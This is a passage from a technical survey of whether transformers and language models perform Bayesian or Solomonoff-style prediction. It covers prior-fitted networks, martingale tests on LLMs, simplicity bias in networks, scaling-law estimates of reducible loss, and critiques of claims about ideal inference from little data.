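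A low training loss did not guarantee good in-context learning. In one setting, transformers with 12 and 16 layers both had a loss of 1.33 on new documents, but the first answered 81% of prompts correctly and the second 85%. An LSTM with a slightly worse loss of 1.35 answered 96% correctly. Prompts are so improbable under the training distribution that a network can predict them badly with almost no effect on its average loss. Li and Teng's bounds allow for this weakness.

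### Training on a chosen prior

Researchers who want a Bayesian predictor can choose the prior themselves. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which are meta-trained on datasets generated by statistical models. PFNs approximated the posterior predictive of standard statistical models orders of magnitude faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores possible parameters through a long random walk. The paper also mentions random code as a possible prior, citing Solomonoff.

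The strongest practical case is TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented in Nature in 2025. It trains on millions of synthetic tables, then fills in a missing column of a table. They reported that on real tables with up to 10,000 rows, it predicted better within seconds than rival methods did after hours of tuning. This is good evidence that the prior suits real tables, but it does not show how closely the network follows the posterior, since nobody can compute the exact posterior for such a complicated prior.

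PFNs output predictions, but statisticians often also want the posterior over a model's parameters. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues trained transformers to sample from this posterior (*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, 2025). On real datasets, the samples were similar in quality to those from MCMC.

In-context learning can be compared directly with Bayesian inference only when the prior is simple enough for exact calculation. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer with the exact Bayesian estimator for training mixtures with 2, 5 or 10 components. The difference between the two was small relative to the exact estimator's regret.

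*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tests transformers on tasks where memorisation is impossible. In one task, a hidden one-to-one mapping links 20 inputs to 20 outputs, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such mappings, and training used only 100,000. After k pairs, the exact posterior predictive gives equal probability to each of the 20 − k unused outputs. A transformer with 2.7 million weights came within about 0.001 bits of this posterior predictive on average.

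In a second task, the network had to track an HMM with five hidden states, and the reported gap was below 0.0002 bits. The paper also reports a total variation distance of 0.018, which is too large for a gap that small, so one of the two figures is probably wrong, though both are small.

These tasks are easier than they sound. In the first, the network can get the exact answer by spreading the probability over the unused outputs, without considering any codes. In the second, each sequence begins with a description of the HMM, so the network has to infer the hidden state but not which HMM produced the sequence. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to filtering (tracking a hidden state) and elimination. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that transformers approximated the Bayesian predictor less well when the data had more dimensions or the prior had more components.

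### Looking for the posterior inside the network

A network whose forecasts match those of a Bayesian predictor may not compute anything like a posterior. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for a posterior in networks trained on sequences from small hidden Markov models (HMMs). An ideal observer of an HMM keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every symbol.

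One of their examples is a process that outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the next bit is the random one. After 10, the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both cases give a 50% forecast for the next bit, but the observer's beliefs about the position in the cycle differ, and so do the forecasts for later bits. A network that stored only its forecast for the next bit would lose this difference.

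Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from a transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, onto the correct belief states. For an HMM with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the map recovered that fractal from the 64 numbers in the residual stream. It also worked on the 80% of inputs left out of the fit. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the map no longer recovered the fractal.

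For another HMM, in which many belief states give the same next-symbol forecast, distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between forecasts poorly (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information that it did not need to predict the next symbol. But a linear map can find information that a network never uses, so this result alone does not prove that the network uses its belief states to predict. Each network was also trained on only one HMM, whose rules it could store in its weights. Learning an unknown source from context requires a posterior over the rules as well as the hidden states.

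A more theoretical approach starts from attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from earlier positions. Each position has a key and a value, and the current position has a query, all of which are vectors. The output is a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on positions whose keys resemble the query. Suppose the query is a copy of one of the keys with Gaussian noise added. If the keys all have the same magnitude, each was equally likely to be copied, and the noise has the right variance, then each attention weight is exactly the posterior probability that its key was the one copied, and the output is the posterior mean of the values.

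Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out when this reading holds and notes that it does not guarantee good prediction, because a mean can discard relevant information. For example, if two equally likely positions have values of +1 and −1, their mean is 0, the same as if both values were 0. Chedid splits the excess log loss into the information the representation has lost and the errors the final layer makes in using what remains. Bayesian attention weights do not make either part small.

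### Which prior the network learns

Even in a controlled setting, a network can depart from the posterior predictive of its own training distribution. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers to infer eight hidden weights from up to 16 noisy examples. They varied the number of training tasks, each a different set of weights, and compared the network with two exact predictors. One averages over the training tasks alone. The other, ridge regression, is the Bayesian predictor for the normal distribution from which they drew the tasks.

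Suppose there is a single weight, the slope of a line. If the only training slopes were −1, 1 and 2, and new data have a slope of 1.4, the first predictor eventually settles on 1, the nearest training slope, while ridge regression approaches 1.4.

With up to 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, whose prior covers only those tasks, and did poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, although this gave it a higher loss on the training tasks than the first predictor had. Training on more sequences per task brought the transformer closer to the first predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression when it was above. The transformer also beat a version of the first predictor that spread its prior around each training task, so blurred memory of those tasks does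 not explain the shift towards ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian because the network missed the optimum for its training distribution. But ridge regression is Bayesian too, with a broader prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, therefore treat training itself as a choice between a memorising predictor and a generalising one. In their model, the network's forecast is a weighted average of the two, and after N training steps the log odds in favour of memorising are

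c · N^(1−α) − complexity penalty

where c depends on how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data, and the penalty reflects how much longer its description is. If c = 1, α = 1/2 and the penalty is 100, the two are level after 10,000 steps. Doubling the penalty delays this to 40,000. A network can thus generalise at first and memorise later, and the switch comes disproportionately late when there are many tasks to memorise.

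Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the penalties with ordinary compressors and fitted only three numbers in each of three settings. The model predicted the transformers' outputs closely, including under conditions not used for the fit, with a mean R² of 0.97 for regression. The model also led them to dispute part of the 2023 result. On a different task, drawing balls from urns, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising.

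They conclude that in-context learning is Bayesian under some assumptions and not under others. This is reasonable, but a prior chosen to explain departures from Bayesian prediction can make almost any behaviour look Bayesian. Their account avoids this problem mainly because it has few adjustable parameters. As they acknowledge, it covers settings where only two predictors matter, and there are far more in language.

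### A coin test for language models

Nobody knows which prior a large language model should have learned, so *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that works for many priors at once. The test applies to exchangeable data, such as coin flips, whose order carries no information. Bruno de Finetti proved that any predictor that treats an endless series of flips as exchangeable is a Bayesian mixture over coins with fixed biases. Such a predictor must satisfy the martingale property, which means that its forecast stays the same on average when flips sampled from its own predictions are added to the data.

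After three heads and one tail, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Suppose we simulate that flip using this probability and update on the result. The simulated flip is heads with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 5/7, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 4/7. The average forecast is still 2/3. If a predictor instead moved to 0.8 after a simulated head and 0.6 after a simulated tail, its average forecast would rise to about 0.73 without any new observations.

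Falck and colleagues gave models 50 coin flips, let them generate more, and compared the results with an exact Bayesian predictor's. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the expected range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Failures were more common over 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were short descriptions of patients. The newest of these models date from 2023, so the results may not hold for current ones.

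Failing the test rules out every prior over coin biases, but not every Bayesian mixture. One mixture of "always 1", "four 1s, then 0s" and a fair coin also fails it. After three 1s, that mixture gives the fourth bit a 92% chance of being 1 and the fifth bit only 75%, because one of its sources switches to 0s at the fifth bit. Solomonoff's M can fail in the same way, since it includes sources in which order matters. On a long enough series from a real coin, M's forecasts converge on the coin's probabilities, so this explanation for a failure gets weaker as the data grow.

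### Why small networks pass and language models fail

Researchers usually test small networks on data from the training distribution. A language model, however, learns from text in which a list of 0s and 1s might be a binary file, a worked exercise or someone's attempt to write a random sequence. The best predictor for such text need not treat the list as flips of one coin. In Xie and colleagues' synthetic data, for example, reordering the examples in a prompt changes the prompt's probability under a hidden Markov model. Their trained transformer's accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orderings of the same four examples, though they did not calculate how much of this variation the exact mixture would also show.

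Long series of coin flips are also rare in text, so a model can handle them badly without raising its training loss much. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were further trained to follow instructions, and this training no longer rewards matching the frequencies in text. Falck and colleagues suggest that this may explain why these models sometimes did worse than GPT-3.

Small errors also accumulate when a model predicts from its own output. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, it makes at least one error in 22% of runs of 25 flips and 63% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues expected this, so they kept most of their tests short and removed outliers. Failures on short runs are therefore stronger evidence against exact Bayesian prediction than failures on long ones. It remains unclear which of these causes matters most.

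### The price of inconsistent forecasts

A model can violate the martingale property and still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian on exchangeable data, since reordering the examples changes their forecasts. They propose to measure how much these violations increase log loss.

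Suppose the Bayesian forecast for heads is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the order in which it reads the earlier flips. The model's expected extra loss over the Bayesian forecast is only 0.036 bits per flip, and averaging its forecasts over both orders would remove it. Chlon and colleagues prove that the extra loss is always the sum of the order-averaged forecast's extra loss and the loss added by using a single order. They trace this order sensitivity to the positional encoding.

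The experiments used two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion weights, and mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into each model's own to rule out extreme values. After 256 flips, the expected extra loss on the next flip was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. With four symbols instead of two, it was 0.039 and 0.022. The models' forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the raw frequencies, especially after few examples, when the raw frequencies give unseen symbols a probability of zero.

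The reply shows that a model which fails the martingale test need not predict badly. Whether 0.020 bits per flip is small depends on the standard. A forecaster would lose that much by giving a fair coin a 58% chance of heads, which is a noticeable error after 256 flips. A gap that stayed at that level would add up to 200 bits over 10,000 flips, while the KT estimator's total regret against the best fixed bias would be less than 8 bits.

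The total stays bounded only if the gap shrinks fast enough. When the 7-billion-weight model had to continue a list of number pairs, the gap fell from 0.388 bits after 25 pairs to 0.131 after 100, so four times as much data cut it to about a third. At that rate the total would grow without bound, and faster than the logarithm of the number of pairs. An exact Bayesian predictor's regret grows logarithmically when it has a few parameters to learn.

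## Whether ordinary training favours short programs

Developers train most networks on text or images rather than on the output of random programs. If such a network favours short programs, the preference must come from its architecture, its training method or its data. Solomonoff's prior makes complicated data improbable, and most of the evidence about neural networks concerns this property. The regret bound, however, relies on the prior giving every program a weight of at least 2^(−length).

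### Networks with random weights

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues studied small networks that take seven bits as input and output one. A table of 128 output bits fully describes such a network's behaviour, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. The researchers drew the weights at random, without training, and measured the complexity of the resulting table with a Lempel–Ziv method. The simplest functions appeared repeatedly, whereas a sample of any practical size would almost certainly miss a given function if all were equally likely. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity.

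One cause is that many settings of the weights produce the same simple function. For example, if the last neuron has a strong enough negative bias, the network outputs 0 for every input, whatever its other weights are. The network produces a particular complicated function only if many weights take suitable values at once.

How fast a function's probability falls with its complexity matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the functions at each level of complexity have about the same total probability. If each instead had a probability of 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 100 would together be 32 times as probable as those of complexity 50. Mingard and colleagues found that an ordinary network's bias towards simple functions roughly cancels the growth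 in the number of functions. They then weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, which makes each layer amplify small differences between inputs. Networks trained this way did worse on unseen inputs when the function to be learned was simple.

Combining the random-weight prior with the fit to the training data, using Bayes' rule, predicted well which functions gradient descent would find. On this small problem, training behaves roughly like drawing random networks until one fits the data.

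The theory behind these experiments, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis published in 2018, gives only an upper limit on the probability of an output, so complicated outputs must be rare but simple ones need not be common. A prior can therefore favour simple functions overall and still give some short programs almost no weight. This matters for functions like parity, which Solomonoff induction would learn after a few errors because its program is very short, but on which Shaw and colleagues' trained transformers failed.

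Zenil and colleagues add that the Lempel–Ziv evidence is nearly circular, because a compressor and a network that both exploit repetition will treat the same data as simple.

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, used a program-based measure of the complexity of a network's weights. They trained networks whose weights each take one of two values on shrunken images of handwritten digits, then cut the weight matrices into blocks of 4 × 4 bits. They took each block's complexity from a table built by running large numbers of tiny Turing machines. The total counts each distinct block's complexity once and adds the logarithm of the number of times the block occurs. Across 200 training runs for each of five network sizes, this total complexity tracked the training loss more closely than the entropy of the blocks did.

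This is weak evidence that training finds short programs. Shuffling the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged but alters the blocks, so the measure depends partly on an arbitrary ordering. It also detects only patterns that fit within sixteen bits.

### From program length to volume

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives an error bound for neural networks that looks much like Solomonoff's. He first considers bit strings of a fixed length, all equally likely. If the strings are 1,000 bits long and a program needs only the first 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 of the 2^1000 strings run that program. Its share is 2^(−100), the weight Solomonoff would give it, although nobody built in a preference for short programs.

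A network's weights can be free in the same way. Bushnaq's predictor starts with a uniform prior over all weight settings in some range, updates it on each labelled example, and predicts with the average of all the networks. Pick any weight setting w* and any tolerance ε. Let V be the fraction of the range in which the network's log-probabilities stay within ε bits of those of w* on every possible input. After N examples,

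expected regret against w* ≤ log₂(1/V) + N · ε

The proof repeats the dominance argument for a region of weight settings instead of a single source. Suppose w* relies on 1,000 weights, each confined to a particular 1/1,024 of its range, while a billion others can take any value. Then log₂(1/V) is 10,000 bits. If ε is 0.001, the bound after a million examples is 11,000 bits, and the billion free weights add nothing to it. The bound holds even if the later inputs are nothing like the earlier ones, because the networks in the region agree on all inputs. Standard results in singular learning theory, the Bayesian theory of such networks that Bushnaq starts from, assume that all inputs come from one distribution.

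But the bound is in terms of volume, and a short program need not occupy a large volume. To connect program length to volume, Bushnaq conjectures that a network's prior gives any program that runs within fixed time and memory limits nearly the weight that a program-based prior would, up to a constant that depends on the architecture. He thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since his definition of a network would include a family of polynomials. He originally expected it to hold for any architecture that can simulate a time-limited universal machine, but could not prove it even for transformers that write out intermediate steps.

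Weights that the program does not need cause the difficulty. A spare neuron with random weights feeds noise into the rest of the network, and silencing it means restricting some weights, which shrinks the region. Bushnaq's attempts kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than one. A factor of two would raise a limit of 1,000 bits to 2,000, which would still be a useful guarantee. The converse conjecture, that a mixture over programs predicts nearly as well as any network it has the resources to simulate, seems much more likely to be true, but it concerns the mixture and implies little about networks.

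A second gap between this theory and practice is that the bound covers an average over all weight settings, whereas gradient descent produces a single setting by moving downhill from a random start. Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that the average and the trained result can agree in small networks. On parity, however, training did not find the much shorter solution that Shaw and colleagues built by hand. Bushnaq also leaves open how to estimate V for a real network, so the bound for a language model is not yet known.

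### What a transformer can run

A network cannot favour a program it cannot run. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take in one pass, however long the input is. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can check whether at least a set number of their inputs are on. The proof assumes that the precision of the network's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

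Suppose five cups stand in a row and a long list gives the pairs to swap. A program a few lines long can follow the list with a loop. But no transformer of fixed depth can do it in one pass for lists of every length, unless TC⁰ equals a class that most complexity theorists believe is larger. Depth that grows with the logarithm of the list's length is enough, because the network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) cites work by Liu and colleagues which found that transformers do learn such shortcuts for finite-state machines.

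Writing out intermediate steps removes much of the limit, since the model runs another pass for each new token and can use the earlier tokens. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can recognise any pattern that a finite-state machine can if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. These results assume a slightly modified layer normalisation, the operation that rescales the numbers between layers.

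Older proofs that neural networks can imitate any Turing machine make stronger assumptions. Young and Witbrock point out that many store the machine's tape in the digits of one neuron's value, which requires unlimited precision. A 16-bit number can hold at most sixteen binary cells of the tape.

All these theorems concern whether suitable weights exist. They do not show that training finds those weights or that a random network is at all likely to have them. Parity is in TC⁰, so the failures on it come from learning, not from a lack of depth. The theorems also complicate the idea of a model's forecast, because if a model writes out its working before it answers, the probability of an answer is a sum over every possible working, which can differ greatly from the probability the model would give in one pass.

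### Claims about language models

Young and Witbrock hypothesise that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method of prediction. Their first main argument is that networks can emulate any Turing machine, so one could build a network for each machine and average the weights, giving more probable machines more influence. They suggest that every setting of a network's weights might correspond to such an average. Their second argument draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large random network contains small subnetworks that would do as well as the whole network if trained alone. If a random network contains something close to every program, training could work like induction by strengthening the programs that fit the data.

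The first argument depends on treating an average of weights as an average of predictions, but the two can differ. Consider a network with two hidden neurons that computes whether two bits a and b differ. One neuron outputs max(0, a − b), the other outputs max(0, b − a), and the network adds the results. Swapping the two neurons gives a second network with identical behaviour. Averaging the two networks' weights makes every input weight zero, so the resulting network always outputs 0. A Bayesian mixture of the two networks would leave the predictions unchanged. Young and Witbrock do not claim to have proved the correspondence, and they note that emulated machines would interfere with one another if they stored their states in the same neurons.

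The lottery ticket argument has a different weakness. Even if a random network contained a subnetwork for every program, Solomonoff's guarantee would also require short programs to have enough influence on the predictions. The lottery ticket hypothesis is about subnetworks that perform well after training, and it doesn't specify how much influence each one has.

Young and Witbrock also present evidence against their hypothesis, including transformers' poor results on sequences longer than those in training. In response, they suggest that a transformer may be closer to a mixture over finite-state machines, or over Turing machines with little memory. This revised hypothesis is more plausible given the limits on a single pass, but the mixture would not be universal, and universality was the reason for the comparison with Solomonoff induction.

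Wan and Mei claim to have a proof. Besides applying to any predictor, their argument has a problem in the formula for the next token. For M̄, their sum over programs built from the language model, they derive that after a long text of t tokens

M̄(next token | text) ≈ t² / (4(t + 1)²) · the model's probability

The fraction is close to 1/4, so M̄ loses about three quarters of its probability at every token. This happens because the code adds two bits for each token, whereas arithmetic coding adds at most two bits for the whole text. Rescaling removes the factor from the forecasts, but it does not bring M̄ close to M. By dominance, M gives any text at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the language model gives it. After 1,000 tokens, M̄'s log-probability is about 2,000 bits below the model's, and the gap between M̄ and M grows without limit as the text gets longer, whereas Wan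 and Mei's approximation requires them to stay close.

They also recommend choosing labelled examples for a prompt by picking those whose correct label the model considers least likely. They compared this with picking those whose label it considers most likely, using ten examples per prompt, on four language models and three tasks (detecting spam, recognising emotions and sorting news by topic). The low-confidence examples gave higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from 13.5 points for a small Qwen model on spam to 0.1 for a larger one on emotions.

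The result is weak evidence for the theory. The experiment did not include a comparison with randomly chosen examples, so the high-confidence examples may have been poor training data, for instance because they contained nothing new to the model. Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error but does not show which examples reduce it fastest. Any learner that benefits from correction could show the same pattern.

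Young's hierarchical model of August 2026 allows a more careful comparison that covers training as well as prediction. The model starts with weights on universal machines, updates them on each document in the dataset, and then uses the updated weights to predict new documents. Young proves that the total excess error is at most the complexity of the dataset's true source, as measured by the starting weights. If that complexity is 10,000 bits, the excess error over a million documents averages at most 0.01 bits per document.

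The model describes what an ideal learner would do with a training set, and Young does not show that gradient descent does anything similar. The model does clarify what a preference for short programs would mean in a trained network. After training, even the ideal learner favours programs that are short on machines suited to its data, and these programs may be long on an ordinary computer.

### What the training objective leaves out

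Zenil and colleagues argue that language models are statistical compressors whose training objective does not favour short programs. Training minimises log loss, which rewards matching the distribution of the training data and has no term for program length. Extra computing power helps the network match that distribution more closely, whereas it would allow a search over programs to consider new ones.

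Zenil and colleagues' argument is right about a learner with unlimited data, for which the prior no longer matters. With finite data, many networks fit equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. The architecture and the training method then determine which network is learned, and Mingard and colleagues found a bias in that selection. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network might learn to search over programs, and that the choice of data can supply a preference for short ones. Their argument therefore shows that minimising log loss does not by itself favour short programs, but leaves open whether trained networks favour them. Their word "lossy" fits the weights, from which one cannot recover the whole training text, but a language model used with arithmetic coding compresses without loss.

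One of their experiments compares a small transformer with explicit searches over rules. Each method saw the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. The 48 test sequences came from a list of 11,250 rules, which only the search methods were given. The transformer, trained on the 16 bits alone, was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Knowing the possible rules helped a great deal, since a mixture that weighted them all equally reached 75%. Giving shorter rules more weight lowered the average accuracy to 65%. This result offers little support for Solomonoff's prior, but it isn't evidence against it, because the sequences were not drawn according to program length.

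### Evidence from real data and trained models

A preference for simplicity is useful only if the data are simple in the same sense. Goldblum and colleagues examined this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023). The theorem in the title implies that no learner beats any other on average over all possible ways of labelling a dataset. Almost all of those labellings are random and cannot be compressed, but networks compress the labels of real datasets well.

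Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could also compress datasets from unrelated fields. Language models gave more probability to simpler sequences even when their weights were random, so training data cannot fully explain this preference. These results are good evidence that one broad bias suits many kinds of real data. They do not show that this bias is Solomonoff's, because the researchers had to use computable substitutes for program length, and a preference for repetition or smoothness could produce much the same pattern.

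Zenil and colleagues came closer to measuring the preference directly by testing language models on digit sequences. They first checked whether any weighted mixture of the digit-printing programs on their list could produce each model's forecasts. No mixture could in 80 of 91 sets of measurements, and the other eleven were too noisy to tell. This result shows little about Solomonoff induction, since M also gives probability to continuations that none of those programs would print.

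They then measured how steeply a model's loss rises with the length of the program that generates a sequence. On their scale, the exact mixture scores 0 and the KT estimator, which ignores program length, scores 1. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 1.42 for a model with 0.8 billion weights to 0.08 for one with 27 billion, as if larger models were approaching the mixture. But in the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 0.70 at 2 billion to 1.63 at 31 billion. Further training to follow instructions or to reason made little difference in the two families where they tested it.

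The scores also depend on how the digits appear in the prompt. Adding a space after each digit eliminated the improvement in Qwen3.5 between 0.8 and 9 billion weights, and lowered the score of a Gemma model with 12 billion weights from 2.47 to −1.74. That drop was about three times as large as the change in Qwen's score from a thirtyfold increase in size. Zenil and colleagues conclude that they have not established an effect of scale in either direction.

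## Whether the gap to the ideal leaves much room for better prediction

Solomonoff induction pays only about K bits to learn a source of complexity K, while language models read trillions of words before they predict well. It is tempting to infer that far better predictors must be possible. The argument for this headroom, meaning the improvement still available between present systems and the best attainable predictor, has three premises:

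1. The ideal predictor's total loss on a computable source is at most about K bits more than the source's own.
2. Present systems pay far more than K bits to learn the same sources.
3. Better algorithms or more computation can remove most of the excess.

If all three premises hold, predictors much better than today's are possible. The first is Solomonoff's theorem. The other two depend on what our data are like and what our computers can do.

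### Yudkowsky's alien message

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gave a strong version of the conclusion in his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*. He imagines a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 by our standards. The stars begin to change brightness, one star per second. The changes encode a grid of 512 × 256 cells with 32 bits each, which takes about seven weeks to arrive. Physicists study how neighbouring cells resemble each other and guess that the grid is a projection from a five-dimensional space. Another grid arrives every ten years. The third shows how the objects in that space accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

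Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. He accepts that data limit what anyone can infer, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But he thinks this limit is far above what his fictional physicists achieve.

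Counting bits partly supports him. One frame of 640 × 480 pixels at 8 bits each contains about 2.5 million bits, and a program for the equations of general relativity might need only a few thousand. But most of the bits in the frame describe the apple's skin and the camera's noise. Einstein's and Newton's predictions for a falling apple also differ by far less than a pixel. Two theories that fit equally well keep the ratio of their starting weights, so if general relativity takes 500 more bits to state, its weight stays at 2^(−500) times that of Newton's theory. M includes every computable theory as a hypothesis before any data arrive, so the claim about the apple is trivial unless it means that general relativity gains noticeable weight, in which case it is probably false.

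The story's point is more defensible than the apple example because its physicists combine a little new data with a great deal of knowledge and computation. They start with all of human mathematics and spend decades studying grids of less than a megabyte each.

### What data determine and what anyone can compute

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 essay, addresses the apple claim directly. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post from the same year by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes two limits that the claim treats as one. The first is how much anyone could infer from the data. If a man says he has three siblings, and that the first is male and the second female, no amount of intelligence will reveal the sex of the third. The second is how much a reasoner can work out in the time available. A map contains everything needed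 to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, but there are about 6 × 10^16 possible trips through 20 cities, and far too many to check if there are a few hundred cities.

The post argues that a system starting with no knowledge could not discover gravity from three frames, even if the frames contained enough information to do so. In its account, intelligent systems get around slow inference by storing patterns they can reuse, as a child who has memorised the multiplication table no longer has to add repeatedly. Built-in assumptions can also speed up learning, but some earlier process must have produced them.

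The distinction is sound, but it does not show that present systems are close to either limit. The post acknowledges that discovering gravity might take few steps, since nobody has defined the task precisely. Its traveling salesman example also shows how much a better algorithm can achieve. In 2006, researchers found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points, although checking every tour is infeasible for even a few dozen. Particular problems often have structure that makes them much easier than the worst case.

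One commenter objected that DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go better than any human, starting from only the rules. The author replied that playing millions of games counts as a lot of processing. Both are right. AlphaZero shows that computation can replace data when a learner knows the rules that generate the data. A predictor of the outside world usually lacks those rules, so more computation can help it analyze the observations it has but can't produce new ones.

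Another commenter accepted that learning has limits but expected them to be "surprisingly high" compared with what humans and animals achieve. He pointed out that multiplication has limits too, yet a cheap home computer from 1981 could beat all of humanity at it.

### Three parts of a loss

A predictor's average loss has three parts. The first is the entropy of the source, which is the average loss of a predictor that already knows the source's true probabilities. No predictor can do better than this on average. The second is the extra loss from not having seen enough data to know the source. The third is the extra loss from limited computation, which leaves the predictor unable to find or run the programs that its data support. Solomonoff induction has no loss of the third kind.

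In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) group the second and third parts as reducible loss. They point out that a well-calibrated model can still have a large reducible loss. For example, a model that ignores the context and always gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated, but it misses almost everything the context reveals.

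Scaling laws offer a rough way to estimate the parts. Researchers train networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fit a formula such as

loss = E + A/P^α + B/n^β

where P is the number of weights, n is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E stands in for the entropy, A/P^α for the cost of a limited model and B/n^β for the cost of learning. The match is imperfect, because a learner that spends more computation on the same tokens can also reduce the last term.

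The most recent fit, by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, has no data term, but an older one does. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted DeepMind's experiments and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, with losses in natural-logarithm units. The table applies their formula to a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and converts the results to bits.

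| Part of the final loss | Bits per token | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant E | 2.62 | 92% |
| Limited model size | 0.12 | 4% |
| Limited data | 0.11 | 4% |

If E were the entropy of text, a perfect predictor would improve on this model's loss by only 8%.

The total cost of learning is the sum of the data term over every token in training. For β below one, adding up B/n^β from the first token to the N-th gives about

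B · N^(1−β) / (1−β)

For 1.4 trillion tokens, this is about 240 billion bits, or 30 gigabytes. The formula predicts far too large a loss at the very start, but the first two million tokens contribute less than a thousandth of the sum. A more serious weakness is that the fit comes from separate training runs of different lengths, while the sum treats them as stages of a single run.

Whether 240 billion bits is far more than K depends on what we take the source of text to be. Much of what a language model learns is arbitrary facts, such as names, dates and places. Ten billion facts at 20 bits each would take 200 billion bits. If the description of the source includes these facts, K is large. If the source is instead a short program for a world in which such facts arise by chance, K is small, but even predicting with the source itself incurs the same loss when each fact first appears. Either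 way, no predictor can avoid this loss. The second premise is therefore plausible for text, but nobody knows how many of the 240 billion bits are excess.

The excess is easier to see on simple sources, such as the digit sequences that Zenil and colleagues used. Every language model tested on these sequences sometimes fell further behind simple counting than an exact, computable mixture ever could, so better algorithms remove the excess here.

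### Why the constant is not the entropy of text

The 8% figure assumes that the constant E measures the entropy of text. But E is an extrapolation of how certain networks behave as they grow, and its value depends on the formula fitted. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas for networks trained on computer code. One gave a substantial constant and the other gave a limit close to zero.

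The paper favours the second formula because a long enough passage occurs only once in the collected text, which seems to leave no uncertainty about what follows it. But a single occurrence doesn't show that the source could have continued the passage in only one way. Any run of 100 coin flips is almost certainly unique, yet the next flip is still uncertain.

The constant also affects the rest of the fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving the constant out changed the estimated exponent for six Pythia language models by nearly a factor of two. A slightly wrong constant can therefore make future improvement look much faster or slower than it will be.

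Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a constant of 0.46 bits per byte, with a range from 0.38 to 0.48, as a working value rather than a measured entropy. If a model's loss is 0.60 bits per byte, its reducible loss is 0.12 bits with a constant of 0.48 and 0.22 bits with a constant of 0.38. The choice of constant alone can therefore nearly double the estimated room for improvement.

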